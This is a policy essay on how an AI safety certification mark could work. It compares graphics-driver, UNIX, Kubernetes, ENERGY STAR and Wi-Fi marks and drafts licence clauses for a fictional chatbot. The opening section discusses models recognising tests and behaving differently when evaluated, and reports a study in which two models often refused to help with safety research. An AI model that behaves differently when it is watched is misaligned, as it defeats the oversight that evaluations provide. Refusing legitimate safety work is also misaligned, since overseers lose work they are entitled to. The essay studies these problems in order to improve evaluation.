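The best-supported remedy for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is to make tests resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 by replaying real conversations, all three signs of this recognition appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In ordinary alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned testing at least 67 times as often as in real use.

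Replaying conversations works less well for dangerous situations that rarely occur, so testers have to stage those. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and others at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. To check how realistic the scenarios were, they compared them with records of their colleagues' real coding sessions.

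*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes between a model recognising a test from its task and recognising it from its setting. If real users also ask for a task that looks like a test, the model will be suspicious in use as well, so the test still represents real behaviour. An artificial setting is a worse problem because users will never encounter it. Adding realistic detail may not be enough to prevent recognition, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

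Making a test more realistic can lower the measured risk as well as raise it. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), measured sabotage by Google's Gemini agents fell almost to zero once researchers made the environment more realistic and gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave. An artificial test might therefore fail a model that would have behaved well in use. Because the researchers changed both the realism and the nudges, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from realism alone.

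Developers can check how realistic a test is by comparing how often the model mentions testing during the test and in ordinary traffic. The developer of the Beam model did this, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for both, except in the jailbreak test. The check takes little effort, but it misses cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, the habit was still 7.0 percentage points more common in tests. In a smaller model the difference was 65.3 points.

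Examining a model's internals may reveal some of what its reasoning leaves out. Feng and colleagues found that holding the chosen neurons steady also weakened an internal signal of test recognition, without reducing accuracy on general tests. An assessor could use a similar method to check whether a model still behaves well when it is less able to recognise a test. But refusals fell in that study, so a bad result would be ambiguous, and outsiders can't examine the internals of closed models without the developer's help. For now, internal evidence is probably more useful as a reason to investigate further than as grounds for a pass or a fail.

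### Which gaps a graphics driver shares

Most of these gaps also exist for graphics drivers, in a milder form. Khronos's tests can't cover every shader, attackers use malicious web pages to look for bugs, vendors can study the public tests, and an update can break a driver that used to pass. A driver also runs inside other companies' software, which its maker doesn't control. But the OpenGL specification limits the operations a program can request from a driver, and if a customer finds a fault, an engineer can usually reproduce it, fix it and add a test. By contrast, people can ask a chatbot for almost anything, and its replies vary.

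The newer problem is that a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Nvidia's drivers detected a benchmark because somebody had written code to do so, and Futuremark could defeat that code with trivial edits to the benchmark. No engineer wrote such code for GPT-5.2, so there is none to delete. Trivial edits to the tests would probably not help either, since the model recognised even private tests almost every time.

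## Who would run an AI safety mark, and why would developers join?

The most informative tests of an AI model require things that only its developer has, such as recent conversations with users and access to the model's internals. The owner of a mark can't force developers to provide these, so a licensing scheme works only if developers volunteer for it. Graphics companies volunteer for Khronos's scheme, but only some of their reasons would apply to AI developers.

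### Why graphics companies join

Customers have little use for a driver that can't run their programs, and software makers expect any driver with the OpenGL name to run what they write for it. A chip maker without the name would have to persuade each software maker separately that its driver worked, which could easily cost more than the one-off $60,000 fee. A company whose driver conforms also gets the patent licence, which protects it from lawsuits by other participants.

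People who buy a faulty graphics driver notice the faults and may buy from a rival next time. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI model may fall on people who never bought it. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the attack harms the hospital and gives the criminal no reason to switch chatbots. Ordinary buyers therefore give developers less incentive to seek a safety mark than a compatibility mark, and someone else has to provide the rest of that incentive.

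### Who could supply the missing incentive

Large business customers could give developers some reason to join. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will suffer if the chatbot leaks data or gives bad advice, so it might buy only from developers with the mark. But the bank has much less reason to care whether the same model would help someone build a weapon. A mark that depended on such customers would probably protect them well but do a poor job of covering risks to the public.

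Insurers have a broader interest because they may pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose a developer pays $4 million a year for insurance, and its insurer offers holders of the mark a 10% discount. The developer would save $400,000 a year on insurance, which would cover certification at $300,000 a year but not at $500,000. An insurer will offer that discount only if it expects fewer or smaller claims from certified developers, and it has no long record of AI disasters on which to base that estimate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies.

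The same paper recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defence. Developers could still refuse to sell to the government, but few would readily give up such large contracts.

A law can require an outside check or reward companies that pass one. The EU's AI Act offers a reward that, like Khronos's patent licence, reduces a company's legal risk. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published a standard written to support the Act. Developers that follow it will get a "presumption of conformity", but only after the European Commission formally recognises the standard. Authorities will then have to assume that these developers meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Holding a private mark would not earn a developer this presumption, so the mark would be useful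 mainly as evidence that the developer had followed the standard.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, the most prominent demand for outside checks comes from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight:

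- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and at first it had no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

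| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

A company can meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract because, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is weaker still, because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

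The Accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management system, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. But the complaint is fair, because one company could keep its promise by hiring a team for six months and another by buying a two-week review of a single control.

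A mark could fill this gap by giving all six companies the same requirements and the same rules for auditors. The companies may not want a mark, because the Accord already lets them say they have an outside auditor without risking failure on a common test.

### State laws and federal proposals

State laws are firmer. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises three sets of measures from 2026, some of which this advocacy group helped to shape:

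| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results |
| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
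| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study and recommend legislation for licensing such auditors |

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to buy an audit. It also requires them to publish a safety framework and update it every year, which gives auditors a document to check against. But each developer writes its own framework, so two companies with very different standards could both get clean audits. California's measures deal with the supply of auditors, and Virginia may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

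Congress may eventually add a national requirement. A discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June, but it has kept the framework's text confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Secret rules may help the government find dangerous models, but they can't support a public conformance claim, because outsiders can't look up what the developer had to do.

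### How much a checker needs to see

Khronos's reviewers see the results a company uploads, and can buy the finished product and test it. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI needs a much deeper check, which they call frontier AI auditing. Outside experts would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would need access to confidential information, such as the model's internals, training processes, allocation of computing power and governance records, and to staff for interviews.

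They would also examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before it is released, for instance if someone steals it or it misbehaves while working for its developer. A mark for released products would not cover those risks.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier developers.
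- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

A submission like Khronos's, in which the developer runs the tests and vouches for the files, would probably offer less assurance than AAL-2. Reviewers would have to trust the developer about which model it tested and whether it left out earlier failures.

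Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, a finding that depended on a filter would expire when the developer removed the filter. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the start-up behind AIUC-1. They therefore have a professional interest in more auditing, which makes their description of what auditors can't yet do more convincing.

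In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is enough settled science to audit against. Cotra argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there is no agreed way to measure it, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) similarly warns that it is very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The difficulty of measurement is a strong objection to a mark for the absence of hidden aims, but a much weaker one to a mark for security practices or incident reporting, which auditors in other industries already check.

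### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has shown what outsiders can learn with deep access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR read a private version of the report and investigated further.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "employee-like access" and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company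 they assess or depend on it financially.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

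On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) criticised the company's August report for understating how much AI was speeding up research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

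Since 1.97 is less than 2, Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. A pass-or-fail rule with a limit of 2 would also have failed to distinguish 1.97 from 1.3. METR noticed the problem because it could see the number behind the statement and was free to comment on the wording. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

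The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that important evidence was missing. Its report includes a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

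METR's terms have varied by project. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review in October, for which METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions affected the conclusions only where noted. The redactions in November may have been heavier because rivals could learn more from data on the speed of research.

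An evaluator that works by invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer that invites it. Anthropic seems to have tolerated criticism from METR. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But Anthropic can decline to invite METR next year, and a developer with more to hide could choose never to invite an evaluator.

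### Four possible operators

A mark needs an operator that understands the tests, can see the evidence, doesn't depend on the companies it judges and can resist pressure to lower the standard.

| Operator | Expertise | Access to models | Independence | Likely route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium, with competitors as reviewers | Very high | Limited, because rivals keep secrets from one another | Low | Members agree on a standard they can all pass |
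| Non-profit standards body | High if it can recruit specialists | By agreement with each developer | Fairly high, depending on its funding | Dependence on members' fees or a few donors |
| Licensed private verifiers | Mixed | By contract, or by law where audits are compulsory | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Developers shop for a lenient verifier |
| Public agency | High on weapons and national security, otherwise dependent on its budget | Potentially the deepest, if a law grants it | Free of commercial pressure but not of politics | Lobbying, small budgets and officials close to the industry |

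An industry consortium would most closely resemble Khronos. Engineers at rival developers know how a test can go wrong and would gain from exposing a competitor's weak result. But Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from other AI developers, and in a Khronos-style review those developers would be the reviewers. They could reasonably inspect prompts, scores and waivers, but no company is likely to show them its training methods. Peer review could therefore work for a fixed behavioural test but would probably fail for an AAL-2 audit. A consortium would be easy to start, since the Accord's signers have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But its six members could easily set a low pass mark, since they would all have to meet it.

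A non-profit standards body can own the mark without selling models, which would also satisfy the EU's rule for owners of certification marks. MLCommons is already such a body, and it writes and runs tests with help from the companies it grades. A non-profit evaluator can refuse payment from a developer, as METR has, but it then needs other funding. A body funded by members' fees could in practice become a consortium. A non-profit body also can't force developers to open their records, so its access depends on how much they want the mark.

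California is preparing for private verifiers, the third arrangement in the table, and Virginia is studying them. This arrangement could grow fastest because audit and security firms already have staff and procedures. For example, Desai reports that the American accountants' association AICPA and the start-up behind AIUC-1 now offer a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1 certification.

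The weakness of private verification is that a developer can usually choose its verifier and pays for the work. Desai gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. Transparency Coalition argues that auditors put their reputations at stake, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, but the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving them. A verifier can also save money by skimping on checks for years before anyone finds out, as TRUSTe did with its privacy seals.

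Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job at a developer. The paper also recommends finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It suggests an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which could withdraw accreditation from careless firms. These remedies make sense, but they would turn private verification into a partly public system that needs legislation.

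A public agency doesn't have to win clients, and it may be the only body that can judge some of the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence and its expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has an obvious interest in who regulates it, but a commercial auditor is very unlikely to get the same information.

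The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Tech Policy Press's *The White House wants to vet AI models* argues that CAISI isn't independent of the industry, partly because it describes itself as companies' "primary point of contact" in government. Funding is another problem, and the think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

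The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under one proposed federal framework, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then let models through by missing deadlines, just as a Khronos submission passes if its reviewers run out of time. Political influence is another risk. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

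Developers' engineers could help write and repair the tests, a non-profit could own the mark and set the pass level, and accredited verifiers could examine confidential evidence. A public agency could accredit the verifiers and run the tests that need classified information. Dividing the work this way would be slower and more expensive than Khronos's process, which needs only the submitter, its rivals and a small committee. But it would avoid giving developers both the confidential information and the final decision on conformance.

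### Would a mark entrench large companies?

Critics worry that certification schemes protect big companies from small ones. Suppose certification costs $500,000 a year. That is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10% for a start-up that earns $5 million. If hospitals and government departments buy only certified models, a start-up that can't afford certification may lose its customers even if its model is safer.

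Large companies may also write the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, August 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the unpublished federal framework, which the government was discussing with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Companies in those discussions can read and influence requirements that small developers aren't allowed to read and so can't prepare for.

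Supporters reply that most small companies wouldn't need the full process. Brundage and colleagues aim their proposal at frontier models, meaning those no more than a year behind the best, so a start-up with a modest model for sorting invoices would fall outside it. Desai, whose firm sells assessments, also wants requirements to match the risk, so that smaller developers can afford to take part. A mark may also be worth more to an unknown company than to Google, because buyers have fewer other reasons to trust a company they don't know.

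This reply is weaker for a small company that does build a frontier model. Its model could be as dangerous as a large company's, so an easier test would defeat the mark's purpose. The operator can reduce the fee instead, as Khronos did when it admitted the X.Org Foundation free of charge. Also, if the mark is a US certification mark, its owner can't refuse a small developer that meets the standard.

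Cheap entry doesn't help small developers if the standard describes how a large company is organised. The Accord, for example, calls for a separate internal team to check the controls and an independent committee of the board. A company with twelve employees may have neither, even if its model resists attacks better than any of the signers' models. Requiring the model to pass a test would treat small and large companies alike, but many of the most serious risks have no reliable test yet. An early mark would therefore have to rely more on organisational requirements, the kind that favours large companies most.

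## What would the licence for an AI safety mark have to say?

The licence for an AI safety mark has to state what a developer promises, who checks, and what happens when a model fails. Khronos has set these terms for graphics drivers, some of them quite lenient. The owners of marks for operating systems, cloud software, household appliances and Wi-Fi devices chose other terms, and an AI licence could borrow some of them and learn from those that failed.

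### UNIX and the promise to repair

The Open Group, an industry consortium, licenses the UNIX name to vendors whose operating systems conform to its specification. Under *The Open Brand Trademark License Agreement (TMLA)* (1998), a vendor warrants that each product meets the standard when it enters the public register. The vendor must also check that the product still conforms after every later change, including bug fixes. The Open Group's *The UNIX Brand and Certification* summarizes this as a guarantee that a product will continue to conform and "will be rectified" if it doesn't.

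The contract is softer than that summary. A vendor that learns of a failure must promptly tell the consortium what it intends to do, and can then choose to:

- stop using the mark on the product within 90 days;
- fix the fault and offer the fix to customers within 180 days; or
- apply within 30 days for a temporary waiver, if the fault is minor.

If the failure doesn't materially affect how people use the product, the vendor can delay both fixing the fault and dropping the mark. It must then tell each customer that they can ask The Open Group to decide whether the failure matters.

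As at Khronos, the vendor runs the tests. But The Open Group (2015) audits the results itself, and the vendor must match every failed test to an agreed fault in the tests or an agreed reading of the specification. The Open Group can also demand evidence later. If the vendor hasn't supplied it within 45 days, an auditor may visit the vendor's premises and test the product there.

These continuing checks have to be funded every year. According to The Open Group's *The Open Brand Fee Schedule* (2003), a vendor pays $2,500 on signing, $1,000 in each later year and $800 to register a product against each standard. Use of the UNIX name costs another $25,000 to $110,000 a year, depending on shipments, with a discount for low-priced software.

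Vendors have to renew each registration, but renewal doesn't necessarily bring a claim up to date. The Open Group's *Open Brand Certificate* (1995) for the operating system SCO OpenServer gives 3 May 1995 as the date of first issue and 3 May 2026 as the next renewal. The certificate is for UNIX 93, which several later versions of the standard have replaced.

### Kubernetes and public evidence

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many computers, and cloud companies sell their own versions of it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) licenses the "Certified Kubernetes" mark. The Linux Foundation explains that vendors submit test results to CNCF for approval. They submit them in a public repository, so customers can read the results and also run the same tests. A vendor has to renew its certification with a recent version of the software.

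This openness does vendors little harm, because most of the software is already public and a failed compatibility test is little use to an attacker. But an attacker could use the results of an AI safety test to find a model's weaknesses.

In October 2025 CNCF's governing board approved a second set of marks, for "Kubernetes AI conformance" (CNCF, 2025). The programme is meant to standardise good practice in "running AI-style workloads on Kubernetes". SourcePulse's *k8s-ai-conformance*, a summary of the programme's repository, says vendors assess themselves by filling in a checklist and linking to public evidence. Each certificate lasts a year and covers one product in one configuration. CNCF planned to add automated tests in 2026.

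The requirements cover things like scheduling, networking and access to the chips that run AI models. They don't cover what the models do, so a platform could qualify while running a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb. Someone who saw only the words "AI conformant" might well think the requirements cover the models' behaviour too, so the owner of a safety mark has to choose its name as carefully as its tests.

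### ENERGY STAR and the gas-powered alarm clock

ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for efficient products, is an example of a mark whose operator accepted makers' own figures. From 1992 to 2010, makers tested their products and sent the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to EPA's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this system by inventing four companies and 20 products.

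GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme certified 15 of the products, refused two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and nobody questioned a heat pump that was supposedly more efficient than any on the programme's list. Real companies tried to buy products from two of the fake firms because ENERGY STAR listed those firms as partners.

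Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. The check worked in two of those cases because the programme had chosen the firm that did it. In another, GAO got round the check by declaring that the product met a safety standard for ozone. GAO showed that a fake company could easily get a label. It didn't examine how well the programme policed products already on sale, so its results don't show that most labels in shops were false.

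Since 2011 every product has needed a test in an EPA-recognised laboratory and a review by a separate certification body before it can carry the ENERGY STAR label. Certification bodies also retest products after they go on sale. EPA's *Verification Testing of Products* sets the minimum at 5% to 20% of products, depending on the category, and the brand owner pays. In 2023 these checks covered more than 1,200 products and led to 74 disqualifications, according to EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*. Some products therefore fail after an independent test has cleared them, which is a good reason to keep testing products once they are on sale.

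Consequences follow quickly. Under EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018), a certification body must report a failed test within two days, and the brand owner then has 20 days to dispute it. Once EPA disqualifies a product, the owner must immediately stop shipping units with the label. EPA publishes a list of disqualified products and never certifies another product under the same model number. (These procedures may change. Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, reported in September that EPA and the Department of Energy had settled a plan for the programme's transition.)

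### Wi-Fi and a flaw in the standard itself

In October 2017, Wi-Fi's certifiers faced a problem that better testing would not have prevented. When a device joins a network protected by the WPA2 security protocol, it exchanges four messages with the network to agree on encryption keys. The researcher Mathy Vanhoef found an attack, which he called KRACK, that could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values should never repeat, which weakened the encryption.

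The flaw was in the WPA2 standard, so a device could follow every rule, pass every test and still be open to attack. *Flaw Found in WPA2 Wireless Networking Security Protocol* (Bekker, 2017) quotes Vanhoef as saying that "any correct implementation of WPA2 is likely affected". The Wi-Fi Alliance, which owns the "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" mark, had certified more than 35,000 products since 2000.

The Wi-Fi Alliance responded by requiring its laboratories to test for the flaw and giving its members a tool to detect it. People who already owned a certified device needed a software update from its maker, and they couldn't use the logo on the box to check whether the device had received it.

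### A draft licence for an invented chatbot

Suppose a fictional developer called Rowan sells a chatbot, Rowan Assist 3, and wants to use a safety mark called Keel. A non-profit owns Keel as a certification mark and accredits independent verifiers. Its standard adapts two of the sample tests described earlier:

- The behaviour test sends 1,000 harmful requests ten times each, with a limit of 1% on harmful replies. The chatbot must also answer at least 95% of a list of harmless requests.
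- In the capability search, specialists spend 400 hours trying, and failing, to get the model to show a named dangerous ability.

If the specialists cost $200 an hour, the search costs $80,000. An AI judge does most of the marking in the behaviour test, but people check 500 of its verdicts at five minutes each, which takes about 42 hours and costs $8,400. Together, the two tests cost $88,400. These prices are invented to make the clauses easier to compare.

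In the draft below, "proposal" means that the rule has no precedent in Khronos's scheme or in the other marks and certificates.

### What the mark covers

> Clause 1. The mark covers one configuration of Rowan Assist 3: its weights, standing instructions, filters, tools and settings. Rowan warrants that it supplies this configuration under the listed name. A customer that changes any part of it may not use the mark for the changed version.

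Khronos lets a company test one driver and list many products under that result, as long as they all use that driver and the same major version of the operating system. If Keel copied that rule, Rowan could test its chatbot and then list a coding agent and a medical adviser built on the same weights, even if they behaved very differently from the chatbot.

MLCommons already ties each AILuminate grade to one exact system, and CNCF certifies one configuration at a time. The last sentence of the clause comes from the UNIX licence, under which a buyer that alters a product in a way that affects conformance can't use the mark until it registers the altered version.

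Rowan can't sensibly warrant that its product conforms in every respect, as a UNIX vendor does, because a chatbot's replies vary, so it warrants a fact that it controls. The Open Group's *O-TTPS Trademark License Agreement* (2022), for a mark that covers a company's practices, instead limits the warranty to "the best of its knowledge". That wording would suit Rowan's statements about its own procedures, but it would also reward a company for not checking them thoroughly.

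Rowan would give the verifier a hash of the weights file to show which weights were tested (proposal). A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the weights. But many of Rowan's business customers write their own instructions, and each would have to pay $8,400 for a behaviour test or do without the mark.

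### Who runs the tests, and which items stay secret

> Clause 2. Keel chooses the verifier and pays it out of licence fees. The verifier runs the tests, on Rowan's premises if necessary. It also repeats the public part of the behaviour test through ordinary customer accounts, without warning Rowan.

An OpenGL adopter tests its own driver, and rivals may then inspect the results. Under the same rule, an AI developer could run a test several times and upload only the best run. Suppose a model is slightly too harmful to meet the standard but has a 10% chance of passing on each run. In five runs it has a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9^5), and reviewers would not see the other runs.

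ENERGY STAR's history supports using an outside tester, and GAO's two successful checks suggest that the programme should choose that tester. A model that its developer keeps in-house can still be checked. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Product Certification Directive 2011-06* (2011) allows testing at the maker's own site, with a certification body watching, when a product is too expensive to buy or not on general sale. Paying verifiers from a common fund is a proposal without precedent in ENERGY STAR, where brand owners pay for their own tests.

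The test through customer accounts is modelled on ENERGY STAR's retests of products from shops. If the chatbot on sale scores much worse than the one in the official test, Rowan is probably serving customers a different configuration.

Under the clause, Rowan would pay $88,400 for a full test and have outsiders in its offices for several weeks. Rivals could still have 30 days, as they do under Khronos, to examine the scores and the public requests.

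> Clause 3. Half of the harmful requests are public. The verifier keeps the other half secret, replaces a quarter of the secret requests every three months and publishes the ones it retires. It sends secret requests only to a copy of the model on a computer the verifier controls.

Khronos gives every adopter its confidential OpenGL tests. If Keel did the same with its own tests, Rowan could train its chatbot on them. MLCommons hides its official prompts but still has to send them to developers' servers. Running the tests on a sealed computer would keep the prompts from the developer (proposal). The computer could be in Rowan's own data centre, so that the model's weights never leave the building.

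Publishing retired requests is also a proposal. It would eventually let outsiders judge whether the secret half of the test had been fair and difficult enough. But they couldn't repeat that half while it still counted, and Rowan couldn't study the requests it had failed. If Rowan disputed a verdict, the verifier would have to show it the request and then retire that request early.

The verifier would need 500 new requests a year. Writing and checking them at two hours each would cost $200,000, or $20,000 per developer if ten developers split the cost.

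### What the public can see

> Clause 4. Keel publishes the configuration's code, the date of the test, the verifier's name, every score, the AI judge's error rates, all waivers and the number of attempts. For up to 90 days, it may withhold details that would help an attacker, but it must state that it has done so.

Khronos publishes a list of conformant OpenGL products but not their test results. Under the same rule for an AI safety mark, a hospital could learn that Rowan Assist had passed, but not that it had scored 0.98% on its fourth attempt.

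The UNIX licence treats test results as confidential and even bars both sides from publicly naming the laboratory, but it requires vendors to let prospective customers read their conformance statements and waivers free of charge. Keel should go further and name the verifier, since buyers can't watch for a careless verifier if they don't know who it is.

Publishing the number of attempts and setting a 90-day limit are both proposals, and both have drawbacks. Rowan's competitors would quote a weak score in their sales pitches, and some developers might refuse to join for that reason. Even with the delay, attackers would learn which kinds of request the chatbot handles worst.

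### Changes that force a retest

Khronos's rule that a new driver version must not fail any test the old one passed would not work for a chatbot. If 0.6% of its replies are harmful, an unchanged copy will give about 60 harmful replies in a second run of 10,000 requests, including some to requests it handled properly in the first run. Rowan would be in breach without having changed anything. If Keel instead let Rowan decide whether an update had made the chatbot worse, the public would be relying on Rowan's own assessment.

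> Clause 5. Rowan records every change and follows this table.

| Change | What Rowan must do |
|---|---|
| Price, or the look of the website | Nothing |
| Standing instructions, filters or settings | Pass the behaviour test before release |
| New weights, or a new tool that lets the chatbot act | Pass both tests before release |
| Urgent security fix | Release it at once and pass the behaviour test within seven days |

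The duty to check every change comes from the UNIX licence, under which The Open Group decides case by case whether a vendor must test again. Sorting the changes in advance is a proposal that would give Rowan more certainty, though some changes won't fit neatly into one row.

Suppose Rowan makes 24 changes a year that need testing, two of them to the weights. Running both tests every time would cost about $2.1 million. Running only the tests the table requires would cost about $360,000. Khronos's single $60,000 fee for OpenGL wouldn't cover one full test, so Keel would need to charge annual fees, as The Open Group does. The delay might bother Rowan more than the cost. If each behaviour test takes a week, the 22 small updates will each reach customers a week late unless Rowan bundles them.

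### When a pass runs out

> Clause 6. A pass lasts twelve months, and Rowan can renew it only against the current version of the standard. If someone finds a serious failure that the tests miss, Keel may add an urgent test and apply it to existing passes.

A pass from Khronos has no expiry date, and new tests never affect it. Under that rule, Rowan could advertise a 2027 result in 2031, after attackers had spent four years finding ways round its defences. CNCF's one-year limit for AI platforms is a better model. Rowan should also have to meet the current version of the standard at each renewal, because annual renewal can otherwise keep an old claim valid for decades, as the SCO certificate shows.

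The urgent test is a response to KRACK, a Wi-Fi security flaw. The Wi-Fi Alliance added a test to its certification programme within days of the flaw's announcement. The proposal here goes further by applying such a test to products that have already passed. This would take away some of the certainty that Khronos gives its adopters, but a chatbot's developer needs that certainty less because it can remove a logo from a website in minutes.

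### Incidents and suspension

> Clause 7. Rowan tells Keel within 72 hours of learning that the chatbot may no longer meet the standard, or learning of any method that gets harmful replies in more than half of attempts. Anyone else may report a failure, and the verifier tries to reproduce it within seven days.

Khronos lets adopters correct factual errors in a successful submission, but its process document doesn't oblige them to report a fault they find later. Under the same terms, Rowan could learn of a serious jailbreak and not report it. UNIX vendors must report a failure "promptly", however they learn of it. A deadline in hours would be easier to enforce. The clause also needs to define "serious" with a number, such as "more than half", because Rowan could otherwise argue for weeks about what counts.

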